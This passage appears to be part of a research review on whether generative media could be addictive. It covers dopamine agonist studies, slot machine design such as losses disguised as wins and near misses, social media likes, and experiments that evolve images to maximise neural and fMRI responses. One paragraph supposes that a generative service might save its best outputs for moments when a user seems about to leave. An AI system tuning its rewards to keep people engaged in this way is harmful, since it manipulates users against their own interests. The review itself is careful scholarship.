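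The largest of the studies described here covered 3,090 patients. As NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* explains, the researchers randomly selected people attending clinics in the United States and Canada and interviewed them. A drug manufacturer supported the work. MDedge reported these figures from a conference presentation of the study:

| Current problem | Patients taking an agonist | Patients not taking one |
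|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues (2026), in *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*, give a more detailed breakdown from the published study: 7.2 percent of patients on levodopa, 14 percent on an agonist and 17.7 percent on both. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar difference in a Luxembourg cohort, with impulse control problems in 15.4 percent of 253 patients taking agonists and 6.9 percent of 217 who were not. Over two years, the problems became more common among agonist users.

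In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, a much higher share of patients, about 45 percent, reported at least one impulse control behaviour. The survey's list included excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication, so its figure isn't comparable with a count of four disorders from clinical interviews.

None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, and patients on agonists may differ from the others. Still, there is strong evidence that the drugs contribute. Robinson and Berridge note that unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to have behavioural addictions. The risk also rises with the agonist dose, according to *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients. Doctors have seen the same side effect in people who take agonists for restless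 legs or for prolactinoma, a pituitary tumour. Fleury and colleagues add that it is more common in Parkinson's disease than in restless legs, which suggests that Parkinson's itself also contributes.

It is less clear that sensitization is the reason. Some brain scans show that levodopa releases more dopamine in patients who overuse their medication or have behavioural addictions than in other patients. In patients who overuse levodopa, the size of the release is related to how much they want the drug, not how much they like it. But Fleury and colleagues caution that the samples are small and researchers still debate whether repeated doses produce progressively larger responses. They describe the evidence of increased dopamine release for gambling and shopping as limited and mixed.

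Agonists could also cause compulsive gambling by interfering with how patients learn from losses. *The neurobiology of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* explains that dopamine signalling normally pauses after a bad outcome, which teaches a person to avoid repeating the action. An agonist keeps stimulating the receptors during the pause. A patient might then learn from wins but not from losses, and would keep gambling even if the casino had not become more tempting.

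Following patients after they stop the drug could help decide between these explanations. If the agonist only raises κ or blocks learning from losses while it is in the body, the behaviour should fade soon after the last dose. If it causes sensitization, some vulnerability should remain. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were less common among people who had stopped agonists than among those still taking them, which fits a temporary effect at least as well as a lasting one. However, the survey compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, found only four earlier reports on how often these behaviours go away.

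Another finding complicates the separation of wanting from liking. Fleury and colleagues describe a prospective study of patients whose mood rises and falls with their medication. Euphoria after a dose was more closely linked to later compulsive behaviour than low mood between doses was. This fits poorly with opponent-process theory, but it also suggests that pleasure may matter at the start, even if wanting drives the behaviour later.

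The evidence is weaker for people who take no such drugs. Robinson and Berridge designed the theory for drug addiction, but they now believe that some people become sensitized to gambling, food or sex without any drug. They cite scans in which compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive sexual behaviour respond unusually strongly to related cues. These studies compare people who already have a problem with people who don't, so the difference could have developed through repeated exposure, or it could have existed beforehand and made the problem more likely. To find out which, researchers would have to scan people before they take up gambling and again over the following years. Some support comes from animals, in which uncertain food rewards alone can produce sensitization-like changes.

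Gambling is also the only behavioural addiction that DSM-5, the main American psychiatric manual, formally recognizes. But the Parkinson's patients became compulsive about ordinary shops, meals and casinos, so a change in the person can be enough to cause compulsion, without a supernormal stimulus.

### Immediate pull and growing pull

Supernormal stimuli and sensitization are different, though writers on addictive technology often treat them as the same thing. A supernormal stimulus draws a stronger response from the first exposure, as the rod did with chicks about a day old. Sensitization is a change in how a person responds to the same stimulus over time. In the formula, an unusually compelling video would have a strong pull at κ = 1, while an ordinary video would gain pull as κ rises.

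The table gives what each should produce on its own.

| Measure | Supernormal stimulus | Sensitization |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting at first exposure | Higher than for the best ordinary item | Ordinary |
| Wanting over the following weeks | Steady or falling | Rising in some people |
| Liking over the following weeks | Steady or falling | Steady or falling |
| Response to cues, such as an app's icon | In proportion to the reward | Stronger than the reward's pleasure would explain |
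| Response to cues after a month without use | No stronger than before the break | Still high, and possibly higher than in the first days |

Habituation should keep the response to a supernormal stimulus steady or make it fall, just as gull chicks lost interest when researchers presented the red-patched head too often. People get bored too, but a generator that kept producing new variations might delay this. Use would then stay high for months without anyone becoming sensitized.

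Studies must measure wanting and liking separately, because asking whether someone "loves" an app mixes the two. Some chatbot trials, discussed later, measure both. Averages can also hide sensitization. If 100 users start with a wanting score of 5 out of 10 and ten of them rise to 10, the average rises only to 5.5. Researchers therefore need each person's scores over time. They also need a behavioural measure, such as how much effort the person will make to get access, because the cocaine users wanted a drug they said they couldn't detect.

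An early rise in wanting isn't enough to show sensitization, because wanting also rises as a new user learns what the cues mean. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a cue's value goes from zero to nearly its maximum in ten pairings with κ fixed at 1. Ordinary learning should level off and stay in line with how rewarding the content is, whereas sensitization should keep increasing wanting past that point, even if the content gets no better.

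The results of cue tests depend on where the tests take place. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. Similarly, a person who feels nothing when shown an app's icon in a laboratory might have a strong urge to open the app at home in bed.

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains that tolerance and withdrawal can hide sensitization while someone is still taking a drug, and that craving can then grow over weeks of abstinence. If apps work similarly, a test on the day after someone quits could miss the effect. In a later test, researchers would need to ask how the person feels and what they expect, because being lonely or remembering the app as fun is an ordinary reason to go back. Sensitization would be a better explanation if a notification sound brought someone back when they were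 in a good mood and didn't expect to enjoy the app.

An experimenter could also have an app show exceptionally compelling generated videos for two months, then switch to ordinary ones without telling users. If people used the app only for the videos, viewing should drop within a few sessions, as they notice the difference. Sensitized users should keep opening the app for longer, because the icon and notifications would still trigger wanting. Habit could have the same effect, so the experiment would also need to make the app slightly harder to reach, which should deter habitual users more than sensitized ones.

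## What gambling machines show about the timing and framing of rewards

Some people play slot machines for hours a day and cannot stop when they want to. The pictures on the machines, such as cherries, bells and cartoon lobsters, are ordinary, and few people would look at them for long on a card. The compulsion must therefore come largely from the money, the speed of play, the way the machine presents each result, and the reward schedule, which is the rule that sets when, how often and how predictably rewards arrive. This makes slot machines a good test of whether repeated exposure can produce compulsive use without a drug or a supernormal stimulus.

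### The design documents

Manufacturers specify a slot machine game in a PAR sheet (short for probability accounting report). It lists the symbols on each reel, the prize for each combination and the payback percentage, which is the share of all stakes that the machine returns to players in the long run. Outsiders rarely see these documents, but Harrigan and Dixon (2009) obtained 23 of them, covering different versions of four games, through a freedom-of-information request in Ontario. They analysed the sheets in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*. They also spent about 60 hours playing the games in a casino, because the sheets leave out speed, sound and animation.

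On the games with mechanical reels, a player could spin about every 6 seconds, or 600 times an hour. The video games allowed a spin every 3 seconds, and pressing a stop button cut that to about 1.5 seconds. The average cost of playing is

loss per hour = spins per hour × stake × (1 − payback).

A player who makes 600 spins in an hour at 20 cents each, with a payback of 90 percent, stakes $120 and loses $12. At the same bet and payback, the player would lose $24 an hour on a video game, or $48 if they constantly used the stop button. At the maximum bet of $3.75 on the 92.5 percent version of Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, one of the video games, the player would lose about $340 an hour without using the stop button.

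Ontario had approved versions of Lobstermania with paybacks from 85 to 96.2 percent, and players couldn't tell them apart by looking. At a dollar a spin, 10 dollars lasts an average of 67 spins on the first and 263 on the second. The more generous version is cheaper per hour but allows much longer sessions. It isn't obvious which is worse for a player with a problem, and Schottler Consulting's *Literature review of the impact of EGM characteristics on gambling harm* (2019), which the government of New South Wales commissioned, found the evidence limited and conflicting. (EGM stands for electronic gaming machine.)

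### Random rewards

Each spin has the same chance of winning, whatever happened before. Psychologists call this a random-ratio schedule, and it makes people and animals respond quickly and persist for a long time after the rewards stop. One reason is that a losing run is weak evidence that anything has changed. If a button paid out on every press, a single failure would show that something had changed. If it paid out on a random 5 percent of presses, a normally working button would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing 60 failures in a row.

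Video slot machines let people bet on several lines at once, which changes how often they get something back without changing the payback percentage. Harrigan and Dixon wrote a program to check all 259 million possible outcomes of one version of Lobstermania. A player betting on one line got something back on 5.25 percent of spins, compared with 33.5 percent for a player betting on all 15 lines.

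*Associations Between Taq1A/C957T Polymorphic Variants and Autonomic Responsivity* (2025), a paper on genes and bodily reactions to gambling, attributes the addictiveness of slot machines mainly to frequent, long play and to random rewards that make the outcome as uncertain as possible. Information theory measures that uncertainty in bits, with 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about whether a Lobstermania spin will pay anything is 0.30 bits on one line and 0.92 bits on 15, close to the maximum. But betting on 15 lines also makes payouts about six times as frequent, so a preference for multiline games doesn't show whether the uncertainty or the extra payouts attract players.

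### Losses disguised as wins

Many of those extra payouts are smaller than the stake. Someone who bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back has lost 5 cents, yet the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a real win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. With 15 lines in play on Lobstermania, 61 percent of the spins that paid anything paid less than the stake. (The paper's conclusion gives 35 percent, which doesn't match its analysis.) About 20 percent of all spins were therefore disguised losses, and 13 percent returned the stake or more.

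Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, tested how regular players react to these outcomes. They recruited 153 people in the lobby of an Ontario casino and analysed 136, after excluding mainly those who had hammered the button without watching the results. Of the 136, 39 scored as problem gamblers on a standard questionnaire. Each person played 250 spins on a 20-line game and 250 on a one-line game, in a real slot machine cabinet. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and paid back 92.4 percent, but they distributed the money differently:

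| Outcome in 250 spins | 20-line game | One-line game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing back | 168 | 237 |
| Loss disguised as a win | 49 | 0 |
| Win of 21 to 80 cents | 21 | 2 |
| Win of a dollar or more | 12 | 11 |

A hidden sensor measured how hard people pressed the button for the next spin, as a sign of excitement. They pressed harder after a disguised loss than after an ordinary loss, and about as hard as after a small win. About 76 percent preferred the 20-line game, and they reported somewhat more positive feelings while playing it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 94 percent preferred the 20-line game, but it also cost more per spin.

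Disguised losses alone can't explain the preference, since the 20-line game also had many more real wins. The evidence that disguised losses mislead people is stronger. In *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017) reviewed 51 studies, and in five of them players overestimated how often they had won. Two studies linked the overestimates to the sound effects. Schottler Consulting adds that players are more likely to recognize these results as losses when the machine marks them with negative feedback instead.

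### The machine zone

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent fifteen years studying machine gambling in Las Vegas. In *Addiction by Design*, she writes that addicted players described a trancelike "machine zone" in which worries, other people and even their own bodies faded away. They played to keep playing rather than to win. MIT News reports that one of them felt irritated when she won because she had to wait for the jackpot to finish counting up.

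The industry's aims were compatible with this. Schüll (2012) explains that designers try to speed up play and maximize "time on device", partly by making seats and controls comfortable for people who sit for hours. She quotes a complaint in a 1985 trade magazine that the time players spend feeding in five or six nickels is worth dollars to the casino. Interviews like hers show what designers intended and what heavy players experienced, but they can't show how common the zone is or which feature produces it.

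Dixon and colleagues tried to measure something similar, which they call dark flow. After each game, players rated five statements, including "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me". Players with more severe gambling problems reported more dark flow. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.57 in the 20-line game and 0.49 in the one-line game, a statistically significant difference. Dark flow also correlated with symptoms of depression, at 0.51.

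Positive feelings had almost no correlation with gambling problems in either game. People with problems were more absorbed but didn't enjoy themselves more. This resembles the separation of wanting from liking, although absorption isn't the same as wanting. The researchers suggest that some depressed people play to escape from their thoughts. Gambling losses could also cause depression, and a single session isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The study also didn't measure whether absorbed people play for longer, because everyone had to complete 500 spins.

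### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two jackpot symbols on the winning line and a third just above it. Manufacturers can make near misses more common than a player would expect. On some machines with mechanical reels, a computer chooses where each reel stops by drawing from a "virtual" reel with more positions than the physical one. Many of those positions correspond to the blank spaces next to the jackpot symbol, so the symbol often stops just off the line.

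Lobstermania achieves a similar effect with uneven reels. The bonus round starts when lobsters appear on the first three reels of a line, but those reels have two, five and six lobsters respectively. Based on the reel lengths that Harrigan and Dixon give, lobsters appear on the second and third reels but not the first about 22 times for every bonus.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses encourage people to keep playing, and many papers treat this as established. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* repeats the claim that near misses on 30 percent of spins increase persistence. Schottler Consulting rates the evidence that near misses produce excitement and persistence as strong. But Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, found serious problems in the experiments that supporters cite most.

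The 30 percent figure comes from an experiment by Kassinove and Schare. People played a simulated machine with near misses on 15, 30 or 45 percent of spins, and then the machine stopped producing wins or near misses. After that, the groups played an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more spins, respectively. The numbers varied so much within each group that a few very persistent people could have raised the 30 percent group's average. The near misses had also stopped by then, so it's odd to credit them with keeping people playing. In another well-known experiment, by Côté and colleagues, every win in the first phase followed a near miss, and a near miss meant a 75 percent chance of winning on the next spin, which is never true of an ordinary slot machine.

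Pisklak and colleagues ran their own test with 296 students, who could win small amounts of money. After 300 spins, the program replaced all wins with near misses for one group and with losses that looked less like wins for the other. Among the 178 students who continued past that point, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they kept playing. Two experiments with pigeons were also inconclusive. The method may be insensitive, because in a further experiment pigeons learned to respond to a signal that reliably predicted food, but even that signal didn't make them persist once the food stopped.

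Barton and colleagues report that near misses raised skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, in ten of eleven studies, and that many players find them unpleasant but say they want to continue. Only three studies found longer sessions with near misses, including the experiments by Kassinove and Schare and by Côté and colleagues. A strong bodily response to a stimulus is therefore poor evidence that people will spend more time with it.

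### Speed and autoplay

*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (2024) found just one direct experiment on game speed, in which Newall and colleagues randomly assigned 1,002 experienced online gamblers to normal or slowed-down roulette. Those with the slower game gambled less money but spent more time playing. A company that measured only time would have concluded that the slower game was more engaging.

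*Offering an auto-play feature likely increases total gambling activity at online slot-machines* (Jonsson, Carlbring and Lindner, 2024) reports an experiment at a real Swedish online casino. For a set period, the casino let people start a series of automatic spins on 40 of its games, and total gambling probably rose. The feature changed neither the pictures nor the odds, so removing the need to press a button for each spin may be enough to increase use.

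In October 2021, Britain's Gambling Commission changed several features of online slots at once. It banned spins faster than 2.5 seconds, autoplay, and sounds or images that celebrate a return no bigger than the stake, and it required games to display a player's losses and time spent playing. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), the Commission found that play became less intense and that people did not raise their stakes to compensate. The Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* draws only cautious conclusions about harm, because the health surveys from before and after the change used different methods. Many people already played more slowly than the new limit, so the speed rule may have affected only a minority.

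### How much depends on the player

Most people who play slot machines don't become addicted, so the machines' design can't fully explain addiction. *A Multivariate Evaluation of 25 Proximal and Distal Risk-Factors for Gambling-Related Harm* cites a critical review that found good evidence for only a few individual risk factors, including age, sex, early gambling, mistaken beliefs about chance, and mental illness or drug abuse. In studies that followed young people over time, most individual factors had small effects. Vulnerability is important, but nobody can predict with much confidence which players will develop a problem.

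The strongest evidence against blaming design comes from a study by Auer and Griffiths of more than 40,000 online casino gamblers. Eight design features explained only 7.7 percent of the variation in how many bets people made, according to *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product* (Newall, Hayes and colleagues, 2025). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study covered only online casino games, so it couldn't show what would happen if people had only weekly lotteries. A figure for all players can also hide a large effect on a few of them, just as average wanting scores can hide sensitization.

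Harrigan and Dixon cite an estimate that problem gamblers provided about 60 percent of slot machine revenue in Ontario, compared with 19 percent for lotteries, scratch tickets and sports betting. The difference suggests that slot machines may cause more gambling problems than the other products, but people who already have problems could also be choosing slot machines.

Even so, the second premise of the "digital heroin" argument looks sound in its modest form. Gambling disorder is a recognized condition, and in people who have it, repeated exposure to ordinary pictures and random payouts accompanies gambling that they want to stop but cannot. It is less certain how much each design feature contributes, or whether the process is sensitization, habit or escape from distress. Money is also an unusually powerful reward, and people who lose it may continue in the hope of winning it back. A product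 that doesn't involve money might therefore produce the same problem less often.

### Likes as rewards

Social media provides a case without stakes. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. They adapted a model of how quickly an animal presses a lever for food. Posting again soon takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. In a simple version of this trade-off, waiting for a time τ has an effort cost of C/τ and a cost in missed rewards of R × τ, where R is the average reward rate. The total is lowest when

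τ = √(C/R).

If likes arrive four times as fast, the best waiting time halves. Cutting the effort to a quarter has the same effect.

People behaved roughly as the model predicts. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18 percent (8 hours) shorter when a user's estimated reward rate was high rather than low. The researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. Participants waited about 11 percent longer between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19.

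The experiment shows that likes affect posting, but not that social media works like a slot machine. The number of likes varied randomly within a range of the same width in both conditions, so the experiment tested the size of the reward, not its unpredictability. Lindström and colleagues also state that their data don't show whether heavy use is addictive.

Posting on social media involves habit as well as learning from rewards. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of the response. Frequent posters relied somewhat more on this habit. Neither process had a detectable relationship with wellbeing, so finding reward learning in a product's usage data wouldn't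 by itself be a reason for alarm.

### Retrying a prompt

Someone who dislikes a generated picture can press a button to get another from the same prompt. This resembles a spin on a slot machine because it takes little effort, the result arrives within seconds or minutes, and chance affects its quality, since the generator starts from random numbers. Most attempts may be mediocre, with an excellent one now and then. A picture that is perfect except for a deformed hand is like a near miss, and an impressive picture that is useless for the user's purpose is a little like a loss disguised as a win.

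Morgan and Ackerman, in *Co-Creative Vulnerability* (2026), apply operant conditioning, or learning from the consequences of one's actions, to the use of language models. They focus on praise and do not discuss retrying. They argue that a chatbot that calls an idea brilliant rewards the user much as flashing lights do in a game, and that people may be especially susceptible during creative work because they are sharing unfinished ideas. This is a position paper with no data. Its comparison with gambling is also incomplete, because a chatbot that praises nearly every idea is closer to a button that always gives a reward. Random praise would be more like a slot machine, but the paper gives no evidence that chatbots praise at random.

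Unlike a gambler, a user who retries usually stakes no money, although services that sell credits charge for each attempt. Without a stake, there are no losses to win back, and a user who gives up has lost only some time.

A generator's odds aren't fixed either. Its chance of producing a good picture depends on the request, the model and the user's skill, whereas a slot machine's PAR sheet sets the chance of every prize and nothing the player does can change it. Pisklak and colleagues point out that a near miss in basketball is useful because it helps a player correct the next throw. The picture with the deformed hand can be useful in the same way if the user changes the prompt, but pressing retry without changing anything is closer to gambling.

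The output may also be worth having, and getting it can finish the task, whereas a slot machine win pays for more spins. If each attempt has a 25 percent chance of being good enough, a user who wants one picture for a presentation will stop after four attempts on average. A high number of retries could therefore indicate a poor generator. It would be more worrying if people regularly continued after getting the picture they came for, neglected other things to do so, and wished they hadn't.

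Newall and colleagues found that giving online slot players a choice of visual themes did not make them play longer. Some of the 990 participants could switch among four themes, while others had only one, and the sequence of wins and losses was identical. The result is limited evidence on whether a generator's endless variety would delay boredom, because four sets of graphics are a weak substitute for new content made for each person. Half the participants also played 12 spins or fewer, and the researchers had excluded people with severe gambling problems for their safety.

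A generator trained on engagement could in principle go further than a slot machine by adjusting its reward schedule to each user. The machines in Ontario draw every result at random and take no account of the player. Harrigan and Dixon note that some British machines have a compensator, which tracks past payouts and influences later results to keep the payback near its target. A generative service could, for example, save its best results for moments when a user seems about to leave. This would require a good prediction of when someone will stop, but not better pictures.

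## Whether generated images can drive the brain harder than natural ones

The third premise of the "digital heroin" argument is that a generator guided by feedback can find images that draw stronger responses than any natural image. The most direct evidence comes from experiments on monkeys in which the feedback was the firing of a brain cell.

### Evolving images with a monkey's neuron

The inferotemporal cortex is a late stage of the visual system, where many neurons respond to complex things such as faces or hands. Researchers used to look for a neuron's preferred picture by testing ones they had picked, so they could easily miss features they hadn't thought of. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used the neuron's firing to guide the search instead.

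Their generator was a neural network trained on more than a million photographs, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture. The search had four steps:

1. The researchers began with 40 lists of numbers that produced random grey textures.
2. A screen showed the monkey each picture for a tenth of a second, and electrodes recorded how strongly the neuron fired.
3. A genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding, kept the ten lists whose pictures had drawn the most firing. It made 30 new lists by recombining the more successful ones and changing some numbers at random.
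4. The generator turned these 40 lists into pictures for the next round.

The search ran for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep its eyes on a fixed point. The researchers also kept showing a set of ordinary reference pictures to check whether the neuron was simply becoming more active in general.

They ran 46 of these experiments in six monkeys. The response to the generated pictures changed significantly in 45 of them, with average increases of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the animal. Responses to the reference pictures stayed level or fell slightly. They then compared each neuron's strongest response to a generated picture with its strongest response to a natural one. The response to the generated picture was significantly stronger in 24 experiments, and the response to the natural one was significantly stronger in 1. The difference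 was not significant in the other 21.

For one neuron that preferred the heads and torsos of monkeys, the generator produced a brown shape with a pinkish top and a few dark spots. Two days later, the team tested the neuron on 2,550 natural pictures, and the best generated images still made it fire more. Another neuron, also tested on 2,550 pictures, responded more to photographs of a person in a mask and gown who visited the animals every day than to the generated images. The difference was small, about 4 percent of the neuron's maximum rate, but it suggests that something personally familiar can be hard to outdo with a generated image.

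The generator could produce images outside the natural range because it isn't limited to recognizable objects. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that many of the generator's possible inputs lie far from any it was trained on, and these can produce images that don't resemble anything in particular.

A larger set of natural pictures would have been harder to beat. If a neuron's responses to natural pictures followed a bell curve, the best of 2,550 would typically be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.8. Ponce and colleagues could test a set that large only on an artificial neural network, where the evolved pictures often drew a stronger response than any of more than 1.4 million images. For one unit that detected honeycombs, the evolved picture drew about 1.4 times the response of the best photograph.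 A million pictures are too many to test on a real neuron, but a model can help choose which ones to test. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a screen that ranks over a million natural images by the response a model predicts for each monkey neuron.

Ponce and colleagues' method matters for the "digital heroin" argument because it needs no gradient. The algorithm found better pictures by trial and error, without information about how the neuron was connected. However, the search took 250 rounds of 40 pictures, or 10,000 showings. With fifteen-second clips instead of tenth-of-a-second flashes, that many showings would take one viewer about 42 hours. A company could spread the trials over many people, but then it would be searching for what works on the average viewer.

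The technique has since become standard. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), researchers ran two searches at once on the same neuron, each with a different generator. They randomly mixed the pictures from both searches so that changes in the monkey's alertness would affect both equally.

### A model in place of the neuron

In the same week of May 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT published a different approach: they first built a model of the neurons and then searched it. They started with a network trained to name the main object in each of more than a million images, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*.

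*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, which reuses the data, describes the recordings in detail. The researchers recorded from V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in three monkeys. They used 640 grey pictures, each showing one of 64 objects against a random background, and fitted a model that predicted the firing at each recording site. They then used an optimization procedure to produce patterns that the model predicted would cause especially high firing, and showed the monkeys each pattern 31 to 51 times.

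This is close to what a company would do with a reward model. A weak point in Karpathy's argument was that a predictor trained on ordinary items might fail on extraordinary ones. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, reports that in experiments of this kind the real neurons' responses matched the predictions. This gives the premise some support, but a few spots in the visual cortex are much easier to model than a person's decision to keep watching. The 640 pictures are also a narrow reference set for natural images, because they have no colour and show only eight kinds of object.

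### Predicted and measured responses in people

Researchers can rarely put electrodes inside a healthy person's brain, so most human studies use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used scans of eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. For each person, they trained a model to predict how every small block of brain tissue would respond to a picture. They then adjusted a numerical description of a picture in small steps to raise the predicted activity in one region, and had an image generator draw the result. When they targeted a region that responds to faces, a picture of a cat gradually changed into faces.

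For most participants and visual regions, the generated pictures had higher predicted responses than the best natural photographs, but in this study that advantage is only a prediction. The predictions came from a second model that the search hadn't used, which guards against pictures that merely exploit a quirk of the first. However, both models learned from scans of people looking at ordinary photographs, so they could make the same mistakes about strange pictures.

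An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023), did find an advantage for generated pictures. It used fMRI to compare natural and generated pictures that were both meant to produce the highest response in a given region. The generated pictures drew more activity than the natural ones in two regions, one that responds to faces and one that responds to bodies.

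Chen and colleagues measured responses only to pictures aimed at the amygdala, which helps process emotion. They scanned six new people, who viewed five sets of 65 pictures, seeing each picture twice. One set contained the photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000. Another contained photographs with a predicted response near zero, and a third contained pictures generated from those neutral photographs to raise the predicted response. The other two sets were natural and generated pictures meant to lower the response.

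The generated pictures in the high group mostly showed faces with strong expressions, such as open-mouthed smiles. These pictures raised amygdala activity well above the level for the neutral photographs, so the method worked in real brains. But they didn't raise it significantly more than the best natural photographs did (p = 0.87). Choosing from 72,000 photographs therefore seemed as effective as making new pictures, though only six people were tested.

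The researchers could have pushed the method further. To keep the pictures varied, they usually stopped the search once it reached 95 percent of the predicted gain. They also used an average of models from eight other people, and they suggest that models trained on much more data from one person might do better.

In the same scans, V4 and some other visual areas responded more strongly to the generated pictures in the high group than to the natural ones. This doesn't establish a supernormal response, because the researchers had picked the natural photographs for their effect on the amygdala, and other photographs might excite V4 much more. An earlier project, *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, also evolved pictures to excite the amygdala, but the target was a computer model of it.

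There is some evidence that which picture draws the strongest response differs between people. Chen and colleagues took the 50 generated pictures with the highest predicted response for each person and region, and found that each person's pictures resembled one another more than they resembled other people's. For the face region, two participants' pictures often included young children, while another's tended to show adult faces alongside bright lettering. Chen and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which pictures tailored to a person drew stronger responses in some visual regions than pictures tailored to someone else.

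*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Much of the testing relied on a model that predicts EEG signals, but a live experiment measured them in ten people. Each person memorized a target picture and then viewed a series of generated ones, while the system used their EEG to steer the series toward the target. Over ten steps, people rated the pictures as increasingly similar to the target. Because the system steered toward a match rather than a stronger response, the experiment doesn't test whether generated pictures can drive the brain harder than natural ones.

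In a separate task, Li and colleagues tried to make people feel better. Participants rated how each picture made them feel, from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy), and the system used those ratings instead of EEG to choose what to generate next. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 in ten steps, which shows that a generator can quickly improve its pictures using a person's reactions. But 0.60 is only slightly above the middle of the scale, and a natural photograph of something pleasant might well score higher.

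### Reward regions and YouTube views

A picture that excites the visual cortex may not hold people's attention. A flickering checkerboard would probably produce a strong visual response, but few people would watch one for an hour. Activity in the nucleus accumbens is a more plausible guide to how much people will use something, because the dopamine pathway that ends there is central to wanting, according to incentive-sensitization theory.

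Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, scanned people while they watched 32 YouTube videos. Viewers had to watch the first 4 to 8 seconds of each and could then stop. They tended to watch more of a video when their nucleus accumbens was more active during the first four seconds, and less when their anterior insula, a region linked to anxiety and other aroused states, was more active.

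The researchers then averaged the brain responses to each video and compared them with the video's daily views on YouTube. Early activity in the accumbens had a correlation of 0.46 with daily views. Together with activity in three other regions, it explained 28 percent of the variation in views. The viewers' choices and ratings did not forecast views, so the scans seemed to contain information that the researchers couldn't get by asking.

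Behaviour predicted the share of each video that YouTube viewers watched better than brain activity did. How much the people in the scanner watched explained 35 percent of the variation, while their brain activity explained 16 percent. Combining both with ratings explained 51 percent, so the brain data helped even when behaviour was informative.

With only 32 videos, the estimate of 0.46 is imprecise, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.70. Tong and colleagues use "forecast" to mean predicting the behaviour of other people, not necessarily future events. The result is also a correlation among existing videos, so it doesn't show that making a new video to raise accumbens activity would increase its views, or that people who watched it would have trouble stopping.

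EEG studies have had mixed results. *Engaging narratives evoke similar neural activity and lead to similar time perception* reports that people were more engaged with the parts of a video where 20 viewers' EEG responses were more similar. But *Your Brain on the Movies* describes an earlier study in which EEG measures explained less than 2 percent of the variation in people's film preferences and in box-office success.

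### What TRIBE v2 predicts

Scanning people is slow and expensive, so a model that predicts brain responses would appeal to anyone designing videos. The best-known is Meta's TRIBE v2, which takes video, sound and text and predicts the fMRI response second by second (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*). The researchers trained it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. Its predictions usually matched a group's average response better than a single member's scan did.

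The researchers also predicted activity in eight structures beneath the cortex, including reward regions such as the nucleus accumbens and the amygdala. The prediction scores there were two to three times lower than in the cortex, though still better than chance in most areas. Outside users may not get even these weaker predictions, because the documentation for one public version, Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, lists only 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex as the model's output.

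TRIBE v2 also has no output for behaviour. d'Ascoli and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation that the model treats the brain as a passive observer, so it can't predict whether a viewer will swipe away or come back tomorrow. Its account of vision and hearing has gaps too. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) lists three well-established features of the sensory cortex that Meta's evaluation did not test, including how early visual areas map positions in the visual field. To save memory, TRIBE v2 averages its video features across the frame before making predictions, which discards most information about where things are. A search for pictures with the highest predicted response could exploit such gaps.

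### TRIBE and YouTube replays

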